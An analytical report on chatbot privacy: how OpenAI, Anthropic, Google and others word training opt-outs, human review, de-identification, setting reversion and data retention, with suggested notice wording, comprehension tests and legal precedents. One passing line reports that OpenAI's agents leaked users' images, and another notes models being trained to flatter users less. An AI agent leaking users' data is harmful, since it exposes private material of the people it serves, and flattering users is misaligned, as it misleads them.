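OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that the label appeals to guilt, since turning the switch off seems to let other people down. The label is also imprecise. According to Christakis, companies use "improve" to cover training future models on chats, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, building software that detects abuse, and ordinary work such as fixing faults. Turning the switch off usually stops only the first two, though a user might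 expect it to stop all four.

He recommends a small number of separate choices, so that a user can refuse training without also refusing, say, the analysis of faults. This would give users more control, but every extra switch is also something else to misunderstand. A single switch with an accurate label would remove most of the confusion:

> Train models on my chats. When this is on, we use your chats to teach our models what to write and which replies are better. When it is off, we still use your chats to run the service, fix faults and detect abuse.

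A company may worry that this label will lead more people to turn off the switch. It probably will, but those people had misunderstood the old label.

The terms need a clause stating whether an opt-out covers past conversations as well as new ones. In its answers about data controls, OpenAI told users who turn training off that their conversations "won't be used to train ChatGPT". This could mean every conversation in the user's history, only new ones, or new ones and any old ones that have not yet reached a training set. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that the setting applies only to new chats, so chats that were eligible for training before the change remain eligible. Anthropic is more explicit, warning that turning the setting off may not affect training already under way or models it has already trained.

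Long conversations complicate this, because a user may begin one with training on and continue it with training off. When Anthropic changed its terms, it applied the current setting to any older chat that a user reopened. Other developers need some rule for this too, and should state it:

> If you turn this off, we won't train on messages you send from now on, including new messages in old chats. We may still train on messages you sent while it was on. We cannot remove what a model has already learned from them.

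The last two sentences matter most to a user who turns off training because of something they have already typed. A company will be tempted to put those sentences on another page because they are unwelcome news.

### Two switches for one choice

A ChatGPT user can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the app or by sending a request headed "Do not train on my content" through OpenAI's privacy portal. On 9 September 2026, the software developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that having two options made it look as if OpenAI could still train on the data of someone who had only turned off the app setting. Thomas Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that this was "flatly false". He wrote that the two were "just two independent ways to opt-out" and that the company respected the choice wherever a user made it.

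OpenAI's help page supports him, stating that "either option is sufficient." The AI Downside, a small website critical of AI and the main source for this account, accepts that OpenAI was right about the facts. It also notes that the company had updated the page within hours of the article, published on 11 September. The sentence may have been there all along, or OpenAI may have added it in response to the complaint.

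Either way, Contente's reading was reasonable. When a product has two controls with different names in different places, people normally expect them to do different things. The portal's wording is also stronger. "Do not train on my content" is an instruction, whereas turning off "Improve the model for everyone" sounds like declining to help. Someone who distrusts the company will assume that the weaker-sounding control does less. During the same days, other users reported finding the switch in the app back on, which made a second, firmer opt-out seem more necessary.

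No one needed to show that OpenAI had ignored an opt-out for this suspicion to spread, and a true sentence on a help page did not prevent it. The sentence has to be beside each control, and both controls should have the same name:

> Train models on my chats: off. You can also change this in the privacy portal, but you only need to do it in one place.

### When an opt-out does not apply

At both xAI and OpenAI, a rating can override an opt-out. OpenAI's wording is clear: "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used." xAI's explanation is poorly placed. Christakis notes that it appears on a help page and not on the screen where people opt out.

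A person who clicks thumbs-up probably thinks they are sending only a rating. They might accept that the company will look at the reply they rated. Few would guess that praising a recipe at the end of a long chat could let the company use the hospital letter they uploaded at the start.

Developers do have a reason to want the conversation, since a thumbs-down teaches very little without the reply and the question that led to it. But this justifies asking for the conversation, and the company can ask at the moment of the click. Christakis would go further and stop a rating from overriding the opt-out at all. As a minimum, he wants a notice that users cannot miss. Two buttons would serve both purposes:

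> You can send only your rating, or your rating and the conversation. If you send the conversation, we may train on all of it, including your files, even though you have turned training off.

Users have no choice over the other common exception to the opt-out. According to Anthropic's help page, the company may use conversations its software flags "to improve our internal trust and safety models" or to "advance our safety research". The first phrase fairly clearly means the programs that look for abuse. "Safety research" could mean studying those programs, running experiments on Claude itself, or training Claude to refuse similar requests. Users who have opted out will care which it means, because only the last would train the model that everyone uses on their conversations.

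There is a good case for the exception itself. If people planning harm could keep their conversations out of the detection software by changing a setting, they would. A developer also has reason not to publish exactly what triggers a flag. Neither argument stops it from stating what it does with flagged chats or how many it flags:

> If our software marks a chat as possible abuse, we may train our abuse detectors on it, even when training is off. We do not train the chatbot on it. Last year the software marked about [number] chats in every 10,000, and it sometimes marks harmless ones.

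The second sentence is the important one, and a company for which it is untrue has to write the opposite.

### The people who read chats

A notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot says users' interactions "may be reviewed and retained", but does not say whether the reviewer is a program, an employee or a contractor at another firm. xAI's phrase "authorized personnel" at least makes clear that people are involved, but a user could easily take it to mean a few senior employees.

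Google is blunter, telling Gemini users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations." Christakis treats this warning as the benchmark for the five chatbots because it turns a fact about reviewers into advice people can act on. But he notes that a task force of European data protection authorities has held that companies may not shift their legal responsibility to users through such terms, so Google must still protect whatever people type.

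Events in September 2026 showed that a disclosure can achieve little when few people see it. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were teaching the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They did not see usernames. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

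King and colleagues had found human review for training disclosed in OpenAI's policies more than a year earlier. Yet someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users did not know people were reading them. Cox also asked OpenAI to show where it told users. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

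Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of them without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI had already addressed consent in an earlier privacy case, arguing that the plaintiff accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

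Both sides could be right about the facts. A user can accept a document that mentions third parties and not know that a contractor might read their chat. A court may decide that acceptance is enough, at least in the United States. In Europe, Constantin points to a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling in a case that did not involve OpenAI. The court held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. By that standard, a developer that hides usernames from contractors must still tell users about the contractors. The ruling does not settle whether a help page is enough for chatbots.

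A notice in the chat window would have prevented most of the surprise, whatever the courts decide:

> People, including some at other companies that we pay, read some chats and rate the replies so that we can train better models. If you turn training off, they will not read your new chats for this purpose unless you send us one. Our staff may still open a chat to investigate abuse, handle a legal matter or help you with a problem.

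### What de-identification leaves behind

OpenAI's privacy policy, as King and colleagues quote it, allows the company to de-identify personal data "so that it no longer identifies you". A strict reader will take this to guarantee that nobody could work out who wrote a chat, but an engineer might mean only that the system has removed the account name and run a filter.

Constantin reports that contractors on Project Lily sometimes saw, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, including past uses of the chatbot and where the person might live. OpenAI first runs a program called Privacy Filter, but warns on the program's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Uncommon identifiers could well include a rare surname or the name of a small clinic, and either would make the user considerably easier to identify.

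Weak filtering can leave personal data in the chats that reviewers read. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). They said unredacted personal data was more common than on similar projects elsewhere. Reporters identified at least one person from the transcripts. Four workers are too few to compare companies reliably, but their accounts show that removing an account name does not make a chat anonymous.

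Among the six developers that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft specified what it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and "sensitive personal data". A list like this is much more useful than the word "de-identified", because readers can compare it with what they typed. It would be better still with the gaps included:

> Before anyone outside the company reads a chat, we remove your account name and run software that takes out names, phone numbers and addresses. The software misses some. It doesn't remove the events you describe, so someone who knows you might recognise you. Readers may also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about you.

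### Short notices, layers and labels

Shortening the terms so that people will read them can lead to more misunderstanding. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) had 749 internet users answer questions using policies in different formats. With layered notices, which put a short summary in front of the full policy, people found answers faster than with ordinary policies but got more of them wrong. Policies that scored better on readability formulas did not produce better answers, and no format made people reliably accurate.

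A likely explanation is that readers stop at the summary and assume it contains everything important. This matters for training terms because the promise fits in a summary but the exceptions usually don't. If "You can turn training off" appears in the top layer and the rating rule appears underneath, readers will wrongly believe that the opt-out has no exceptions. If space is short, a drafter should cut explanation before exceptions.

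Privacy labels, which set out a company's practices in a fixed table like the nutrition panel on food, have done better. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) compared a standard table and two shorter versions of it with full and layered policies, using 764 participants. People were faster and more accurate with the standard formats, and liked them more. Labels help partly because the same row means the same thing at every company, so a developer that designs its own gets only some of the benefit. The eight matters discussed here, from the default to de-identification, could be the rows of a shared label.

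Where a notice appears matters as well as its format. King and colleagues found that pages linked from the chat window were sometimes clearer than the main policy, and they cite research suggesting that people pay more attention to information that appears at the point where they need it. The sentence about ratings belongs next to the rating button, even if the label also includes it.

### A comprehension test

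Lawyers can tell a developer whether its terms are accurate, but finding out whether people understand them requires asking people. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and he found no large, nationally representative survey of what users think happens to their chats.

The test should ask about situations, because people answer questions such as "Do you understand the policy?" mostly out of politeness. These ten situations fit the wording suggested above and assume a personal account unless stated otherwise.

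| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Ana opened an account yesterday and changed nothing. May the company train on her chats? | Yes |
| Ana also has an account from her employer. Does her personal setting cover it? | No |
| Ben turned training off in the app. Must he also use the privacy portal? | No |
| May the company train on a chat that Ben had last month, when training was on? | Yes |
| May it train on an ordinary chat that he has tomorrow? | No |
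| Ben sends only a rating. May the company train on that conversation? | No |
| Ben sends a rating and the conversation. May it train on all of it? | Yes |
| The software marks one of Ben's chats as possible abuse. May the company train its abuse detectors on it? | Yes |
| Could someone at another company read one of Ana's chats? | Yes |
| Ana uploads a hospital letter. Will the software always remove the consultant's name? | No |

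Half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a person who gives the same answer to every question scores only five. People should also be able to answer "not sure".

The first round needs about ten people, who read the text and explain aloud what they think it means. If one reader in five shares a particular misreading, the chance that at least one of the ten will reveal it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Their explanations also show the drafter why people misread the text, which can't be learned from scores.

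The second round needs 100 people who have never seen the text and do not work for the company. They should have the text in front of them while they answer, because the aim is to test the wording, not their memory. Participants should vary in education, and the company should test each translation separately.

A reasonable pass mark is 87 correct answers out of 100 on each question. It follows from a decision that a sentence is not good enough if only 80% of readers understand it. If that were the true figure, the chance of reaching the mark by luck would be

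P(X ≥ 87) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 87 to 100, ≈ 4.7%.

A sentence that 90% of readers understand would pass about 88% of the time. The 80% threshold is a judgement, and a strict reviewer could defend a higher one because one in five of 1.2 billion weekly users is 240 million people.

Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Someone who wrongly thinks that Ben must use the portal as well will waste two minutes, but someone who wrongly thinks that nobody can read Ana's chat may type something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. For each question where a wrong answer makes the company seem safer than it is, it makes sense to set a second limit of 4 such answers per 100 people. A sentence that misled one reader in ten this way would stay within that limit only about 2% of the time.

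With ten questions, even a good text will often fail somewhere. If 90% of readers understood each sentence and the results were independent, the text would pass all ten only about a quarter of the time. The company should rewrite any sentence that fails and test it on 100 new people. It should not repeat the test with the old wording, because a sentence that only 80% understand has about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

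A separate group of 100 should sign up in the usual way, use the chatbot for a while and answer the same questions without being shown the terms. Their answers will show whether the information reaches people. If 90 readers in the first group know that contractors may read chats, but only 20 in this one do, the sentence is clear but in the wrong place. OpenAI's help page might have passed the first test, but the reaction to Project Lily suggests that it would have failed the second.

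An outsider can run all of this without the developer's help, since the terms and settings screens are public and a newspaper, consumer group or regulator can afford to pay 100 volunteers. A cheaper check is for two people to answer the ten questions separately from the developer's own pages, noting where they found each answer and how long it took. Where they disagree, or where either has to guess, the wording should be revised. The outsider can also ask the developer for the questions, dates, exact text and scores from its own test, including the scores of drafts that failed.

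## Building a privacy setting that stays as the user left it

A user who understands the training terms and opts out still relies on the developer to keep that choice in place. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users said that OpenAI had not done this. The evidence consists of their own reports, and nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately turned the training setting back on.

### The September 2026 reports

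The complaints gathered on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on 9 and 10 September. According to The AI Downside, one user there accused OpenAI of repeatedly re-enabling the setting that allows training. This user claimed to have written down the date they switched it off and to have later found it on again. Many replies described the same thing. One person had turned the setting off "last week" and "checked this morning and voila, it was on". Another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app.

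Other users had no such trouble. Several, notably in the European Union, wrote that their switch had stayed off for months or even years.

An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company is painstaking about privacy and does far more than the law requires, but did not explain why anyone's switch might have moved. Sottiaux used the phrase "flatly false" about a different complaint, that users need to opt out in two places. (Willison identifies him as Thibault Sottiaux, engineering lead for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The AI Downside calls him Thomas.) He also said that OpenAI respects a choice wherever the user makes it, but OpenAI could honour every choice in its records and still train on these users' chats if the records were wrong.

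A forum thread cannot show how common setting reversion is, because people whose setting had changed had a reason to post and few others did. Few people complain when training turns itself off, so even if a fault switched the setting on and off equally often, nearly every report would be about training coming back on.

### What could move a switch

A training setting exists in at least three places: the user's screen, the developer's records, and whatever source the system that selects training data uses. These can differ. If a user has opted out and only the screen is wrong, the user may be alarmed, but no chats go into training. If the screen is right but the selection system is wrong, chats can go into training without the user suspecting it.

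Several explanations fit the reports, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it would look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stored per browser or device | Off in one browser and on in another at the same moment | Screenshots from both, taken together |
| Choice stored per plan or workspace | Changes when the user switches workspace, then changes back | Both workspaces, side by side |
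| Second account | The chat history is different too | The email address shown in the settings |
| Lapsed subscription | Comes on after a failed payment or a change of plan | Billing dates beside the date of the change |
| Migration that restores defaults | Many accounts change soon after an update | The developer's count of changes per day |
| Faulty memory, or a change that never saved | The developer has no record that the user turned it off | The server's log for that account |
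| Deliberate reset | Many accounts change without any action by their users | An instruction to do it, in code or internal messages |

OpenAI's documents make the per-device explanation unlikely for anyone who was signed in. The setting "applies to your account and is not tied to a specific device", according to *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the choice is saved in the browser, so they would have to make it again in a different browser, and probably after clearing the browser's data.

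Workspaces could cause more confusion, because someone with both a personal workspace and an employer's has two settings with opposite defaults. Voice mode and Codex also have separate controls. In Codex, a setting called "Include environments" governs whether OpenAI can train on extra material from a programmer's files, and neither of the two ChatGPT opt-outs changes it. A programmer who opted out in ChatGPT and later found "Include environments" switched on could easily conclude that the original choice had not held.

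The user who resubscribed had also updated the app, so a lapsed subscription and a faulty update are equally plausible explanations for that report. OpenAI gives Free, Plus and Pro accounts the same default, so switching between these plans should not require changing the setting.

Faulty memory is a poor explanation when someone wrote down the date or made the change only a week earlier. A change that never saved fits both cases better. OpenAI instructs website users to turn the switch off and then select "Done". If closing the window without selecting "Done" discards the change, some careful people will remember turning off a setting that never changed. Reports would then come mainly from website users, since the phone instructions don't include that step.

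Migrations are riskier than ordinary updates because engineers move every user's choices from one format to another. ChatGPT went through a migration in April 2024, when OpenAI let users opt out of training and still keep their chat history. BGR, a technology news site, quotes the company's promise: "If you've previously opted out, your choice will remain." To keep that promise, OpenAI had to translate every old choice correctly into the new setting. Restoring a backup carries a similar risk, because a week-old copy of the settings undoes any choice users have made since.

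Privacy settings can change by accident at large companies. In May 2018, a bug at Facebook set the suggested audience for new posts to "public" for as many as 14 million people, whatever audience they had chosen before. Facebook restored the audience of the affected posts and notified those users.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI reset the switches on purpose. The AI Downside finds no evidence of this and takes the regional differences in the reports as a sign of a messier cause. Those differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that wanted to reset switches secretly would have good reason to leave out countries with strict privacy laws, and companies often release updates one region at a time. A better argument against a deliberate reset is that OpenAI had little to gain. It can already train on the chats of everyone who leaves the default alone, and a secret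 reset would leave traces that an employee could leak or a court could demand. A deliberate reset is therefore improbable, though only the company's logs could rule it out.

A published change of default can also look like a reversion. Anthropic, for example, changed its default in 2025, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. A user who clicked past the announcement could later find training turned on and not remember allowing it. This explanation is the easiest to check because the terms are dated.

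Evidence that looks technical can be misleading too. In *Bug fix*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a business customer with the username tom21 asked why a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, contained "isOptedOut: false" when the account was set not to share data. Someone replied that the entry only controlled whether the cookie held details such as the user's name and email address, and had nothing to do with training. The customer had reason to worry, having found web pages that linked the entry to training, and asked OpenAI to document or remove it. The person who replied conceded the point.

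### How 50,000 accounts can change by accident

Suppose a chatbot has a billion accounts and 5% of them, or 50 million, have opted out of training. An update then loses that choice for 0.1% of those accounts, which switches training on for 50,000 people who had refused it. The engineers could truthfully report that the update preserved 99.9% of opt-outs.

If one in 50 of these people checks the setting in the following weeks, 1,000 will find it on. If one in 20 of those writes about it, there will be 50 posts, enough for a long thread and some newspaper articles. The posts would all be accurate, even if an employee sincerely replied that the company takes great care. News coverage then leads more people to check. After OpenAI's agents leaked users' images, for example, Scripps News published opt-out instructions in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

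If the company had deliberately reset all 50 million accounts, we would expect 50,000 posts under the same assumptions, and everyone who checked would find the switch back on. Users whose setting has stayed off for years are therefore good evidence against a reset of everyone, but no evidence against a deliberate reset of one account in a thousand, which would produce the same 50 posts as the accident.

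Small losses also add up. If the company releases 24 updates a year and each loses 0.1% of the opt-outs at random, the share of opted-out accounts that lose their setting at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4%,

or about 1.2 million people.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault. With 100 test accounts, the chance of seeing even one lost opt-out is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The company would need about 3,000 test accounts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

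### Why a lost choice tends to stay lost

Most of the 50,000 people in the example would never find out, because people rarely change a setting from its default. In an experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, published in 2002 as *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, people completed an online health survey and were then asked whether they could be contacted for more surveys. The share who agreed was 48% when they had to tick a box to be contacted and 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. The wording of the question changed along with the default, so the difference is not due to the default alone.

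Other studies confirm that defaults matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 of them in 2019, with nearly 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such a small intervention. The effect varied a great deal between studies and was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

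These experiments measured how people respond to a default they have not yet changed. Someone whose opt-out disappears has already made the effort to reject the default, and would probably do so again on learning that it had returned. But they think their opt-out still applies and have no reason to check the setting, so inertia now keeps them on the default too.

A fault that turns training back on after a user has turned it off gives the developer more data. The developer therefore has less reason to look for it than for a fault that turns training off, which would reduce its supply of data and might set off an alarm. Over several years, a company that never intended to override anyone could repair most of the faults that reduce its data while leaving most of the faults that override users' choices.

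### When regulators and courts judged a switch

The closest legal precedent for a company changing a user's setting is a US Federal Trade Commission case against Facebook. The agency alleged that in December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users might have marked as private, such as friends lists, without warning them or asking their approval. A settlement that became final in 2012 required Facebook to get people's express consent before any change that overrode their privacy preferences. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order in several ways.

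In the Google cases, privacy settings stayed as users left them but did less than users believed. In 2018 Associated Press reporters found that Google still stored the movements of people who had paused a setting called Location History, because a different setting, Web & App Activity, also saved locations and was on by default. Australia's Federal Court held that Google had misled some Android users into thinking that only Location History affected whether it stored their location. American states brought and settled similar claims. Google said the largest joint settlement, with 40 states, concerned outdated policies the company had already changed.

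*Rodriguez v. Google* is more relevant to AI developers. Users who had turned off Web & App Activity sued because Google software built into other companies' apps kept sending Google data about what they did in those apps. Google said that the data was pseudonymous, identified by a code instead of a name, and that it stored the data separately from people's accounts. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found Google liable on two of three privacy claims and awarded $425.7 million to a class of about 98 million people, or roughly $4.34 each. The jury found no malice, so it awarded no punitive damages.

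| Case | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, location settings | A$60 million | Penalty ordered by the court in 2022 |
| 40 US states, location settings | $391.5 million | Settled in 2022 |
| California, location settings | $93 million | Settled in 2023 |
| Texas, location settings, private browsing and biometric data | $1.375 billion | Settled in 2025 |
| *Rodriguez*, Web & App Activity | $425.7 million | Jury verdict in 2025, which Google said it would appeal; in January 2026 the judge refused to add $2.36 billion in profits |

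An AI developer that keeps using de-identified chats after an opt-out might expect to defend itself much as Google did. The jury's verdict in that case suggests that ordinary people take "off" to mean that collection stops, whether or not the data has a name attached. A company also cannot count on the absence of malice to protect it. The verdict came from one jury under California law, does not bind other courts, and could still be overturned on appeal.

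### Designing the setting

When someone opens an account, the developer should immediately record the training setting and the date, even if the user hasn't changed anything. In that case, the setting would be recorded as "on, by default". Every account then has a record, so a missing one always means that something has gone wrong.

The developer can then safely treat a missing record as a refusal. If it lost the records of one million of its billion accounts, it would give up training data from 950,000 people who had left the setting on, a thousandth of its supply, until it repaired the fault. If it assumed permission instead, it would train on data from 50,000 people who had refused, and it could not take back what a model had learned from them.

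Each account should have one record of its privacy setting, which every app, plan and device reads. OpenAI's two opt-out routes, for example, should both update that record. Only the user, or a parent or administrator if the account has one, should be able to change it. The database should reject any change that one of these people didn't make, so that a billing system or an app update can't alter the setting even by mistake. People who use the chatbot without signing in have no account to hold a record, so the developer should leave their chats out of training unless they turn training on in that browser.

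Some controls will have to stay separate, since a programmer may reasonably want to share chats but keep a company's code private. One page should show all the controls, their current settings and any exceptions. Daybreak, for example, is one of OpenAI's "Trusted Access" programs for sensitive work such as cyber security, and OpenAI may use what people type in it to improve its models even when their training setting is off. Someone in such a session should see on the screen that their usual choice does not apply.

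Next, the user needs a dated history to look at and download. An illustrative one might look like this.

| Date | Event | Training | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January, 10:12 | Account opened | On | Default |
| 9 March, 18:40 | Switch turned off on the website | Off | You |
| 2 June, 07:05 | Plan changed from Plus to Free | Off | No change |
| 15 July, 03:00 | App updated | Off | No change |

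With this page, most of the people in the September thread could have found the cause themselves. Someone who had never pressed "Done" would see no entry for March, and someone with a second account would see a different opening date. The company should add new lines but never edit old ones, so that a correction appears beside the mistake.

The company should notify users before any change it wants to make, and leave the setting off if they don't respond. It should also send a message whenever the setting goes from off to on, even if the user seems to have made the change, as banks do when a customer's address changes. The message lets the user catch changes caused by faults that the database rule missed or by another person using the same computer. Users will receive very few of these messages, because few people who have opted out choose to opt back in.

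None of this helps if the system that selects training data uses a different copy of the setting. Twitter disclosed this type of fault in August 2019, when it said it might have shared some users' data with advertising partners without their permission. If a developer copies settings to its training system once a night, that system will have the wrong setting for anyone who has opted out since the last copy. The selecting system should instead look up the dated history for each message to check whether training was on when the user sent it.

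The company has to check each user's recorded choice before de-identification, because nobody can look it up once the link to the account is gone. Holding chats for a set time, say 30 days, and checking the record again before removing the link also helps. If the company finds a fault within those 30 days, the fault does no lasting harm. This delays the use of new chats by a month, which seems short next to the months that developers spend training a large model.

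Finally, the company should compare every record before and after each update, which needs no sampling because the records are complete. Engineers count the accounts where the setting went from off to on without the user changing it, and the count should be zero. They should also release each update to a small group first. In the example, an update released to 1% of accounts would reach 500,000 people who had opted out, and the comparison would find 500 lost choices before the update reached the other 49,500 people at risk. Test accounts are still useful for unusual sequences, such as cancelling and resubscribing, leaving an employer's workspace, reinstalling the app or restoring a backup.

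If a choice is lost anyway, the company should restore it from the history, remove the affected chats from any training set it has not yet used, and tell each person the dates on which the setting was wrong. It should also publish the number of affected accounts. A company that announced 50,000 lost opt-outs among 50 million accounts would face brief criticism in the press, but it would leave much less room for speculation about the remaining accounts.

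### How an outsider can tell

The quickest check is to look for a change history on the settings page. If there is none, users can keep their own by turning the switch off, saving the change, reloading the page and taking a screenshot that shows the date, email address and workspace. They can repeat this after an app update or a change of plan, and otherwise every few months. If the switch moves, the screenshots will rule out a second account, another workspace and an unsaved change as the cause. None of the September reports ruled out all three.

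As part of a request for their own data, a user can ask the developer when the setting changed and what changed it. A developer that keeps this history can answer in minutes. Without a record of when a user opted out, a developer will have difficulty showing that it excluded the right chats from training.

A journalist or regulator should ask the developer how many accounts had the setting change from off to on in the past year without any action by the user. "None" is a good answer only if the developer can also describe the comparison it ran and how often it ran it. OpenAI's reply in September, which amounted to "we take privacy seriously", does not address the question.

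Users who still doubt the setting can use OpenAI's temporary chats, which stay out of training whatever the account's setting is. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the setting again. Users still have to trust OpenAI to exclude temporary chats, but losing the account's setting would not affect that exclusion. Neither screenshots nor temporary chats show whether the system that selects training data follows the user's recorded choice, and an outsider would need access to the developer's own systems to find out.

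## Stating what is kept and for how long, including the model's reasoning

A developer can honor a user's opt-out from training and still keep the chat for years, because training and storage follow separate rules. The clearest way to state the storage rules is a table with a row for each kind of data. Each row gives the normal retention period, the events that extend it, and who may read the data in the meantime.

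### Building the table

Every retention period needs a starting point, since 30 days from sending a message can end long before 30 days from deleting it. It should also be clearly marked as a maximum or a minimum, because a reader in a hurry will take both "up to 30 days" and "at least 30 days" to mean 30 days. An outsider who finds no published answer should write "Not stated", because a blank cell looks like an oversight and a guess could be mistaken for the developer's commitment. A developer should not use that entry in its own table.

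The rows for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini. Some entries on who may read the data come from the policies described earlier.

| Data | Normal period | What lengthens it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | De-identification before the deletion; security or legal needs, with no limit stated | Authorised staff and contractors, for listed purposes |
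| ChatGPT: temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Saving it, which makes it an ordinary chat | Not stated separately |
| ChatGPT: rated chat | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated separately |
| Claude: chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Legal duties, disputes, enforcement of rules | Nobody by default |
| Claude: training copy, if the setting is on | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Research or statistics, with no limit stated | Not stated |
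| Claude: flagged chat | Up to 2 years; its safety scores up to 7 | Legal duties, enforcement | Staff who enforce the rules |
| Claude: rated chat | 5 years | Legal duties, enforcement | Staff, under the feedback exception |
| Gemini: saved chat | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Security, fraud prevention, legal needs | Reviewers, including outside contractors |
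| Gemini: temporary chat, or Keep activity off | 72 hours | Sending feedback | Reviewers, for safety |
| Gemini: reviewed or rated chat | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it | Not stated | Reviewers, without the account name |
| All three: reasoning trace | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Most people never delete their chats, and the three companies keep those chats for different lengths of time. Google erases Gemini chats after 18 months. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, and Anthropic gives no end date for chats left in the history.

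Deleting a chat may also not delete its attachments. OpenAI can save uploads separately, in areas called Library and Space, and removes them with the chat only if a checkbox appears and the user leaves it ticked. Someone who deletes a chat about a hospital letter could still have the photograph of the letter in their account.

Business customers who reach a model through an API have shorter periods on the whole, but more places where data can collect.

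| Data | Normal period | What lengthens it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Law, or protecting its services or other people | Not stated for ordinary logs |
| OpenAI: stored conversations and files | Until the customer deletes them | The customer not deleting them | Not stated |
| Anthropic: prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Flags (2 years, scores 7), feedback (5 years), law | Not stated for ordinary models |
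| Anthropic: its most capable models | At least 30 days | Safety investigations, law | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | Separate customer-owned logs, on by default in new projects | Authorised staff, after suspicious activity |
| Google Cloud: flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Not stated | Authorised staff |

Anthropic's 30-day figure comes from its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*. In *API and data retention*, a page for programmers, Anthropic writes that conversation content "is not retained by default", except with its most capable models. Perhaps the programmers' page covers only what each feature needs to store and leaves out logs for catching abuse. A compliance officer who read only one of the pages would not know to ask about the difference.

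How long Google keeps prompts depends on where the customer buys access to its models. According to Google's *Usage policies* for the Gemini API, the company keeps prompts, their context and the output for 55 days. Google Cloud, which sells the same family of models to larger organisations, may log prompts for up to 90 days if its software detects suspicious activity, but it exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026 also log ordinary calls by default, for the customer's own use.

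### Why "deleted within 30 days" misleads

The 30-day figure applies to the ordinary copy of a chat in normal circumstances. OpenAI, for example, does not state how soon it de-identifies a chat, after which its promise to delete no longer applies. Users will rarely delete a chat in time if this happens within an hour, but those who delete promptly are safe if it happens after 30 days. Publishing the timing would tell users how quickly they need to act.

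Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat that the user has deleted, but if the user had training turned on, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. It can keep its promise only if something still links that copy to the deleted chat. Anthropic should explain whether such a link exists, since a copy that it can still trace to a user is less anonymous than "de-identified" suggests.

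Developers keep chats flagged for safety longer because they would otherwise lose track of people who return to the same harmful project every few months. They keep rated chats longer because ratings are useful for training, but a user who praises a recipe in Claude with one click extends the storage of that conversation from 30 days to five years.

Backups are copies that a company keeps in case its main systems fail. OpenAI mentions them only for Library files in business workspaces, where backups may keep a deleted file for up to 30 more days. Its promise to delete chats "from its systems" ought to include backups, but it would help if OpenAI confirmed this.

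A developer could state all of this in a paragraph, with its own figures in the brackets:

> When you delete a chat, we remove it from your history immediately and from our systems, including backups, within 30 days. We keep a copy for up to [2 years] if our software marked the chat as possible abuse, for [5 years] if you rated a reply, and for as long as a court requires. We remove your name from training copies [30 days] after you send a message. After that, deleting the chat does not delete the training copy.

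### One deleted conversation, followed to the last copy

Suppose Ana has a personal account with training switched on, and she asks Claude whether her father's dose of a heart drug could kill him. Anthropic's software flags the question as possible abuse. Ana finds the answer evasive, clicks thumbs-down, and deletes the chat the next day.

| Time since the conversation | What goes | What may remain |
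|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The chat in Ana's history | Every stored copy |
| Day 31 | The ordinary stored copy | The flagged, rated and training copies; the safety scores |
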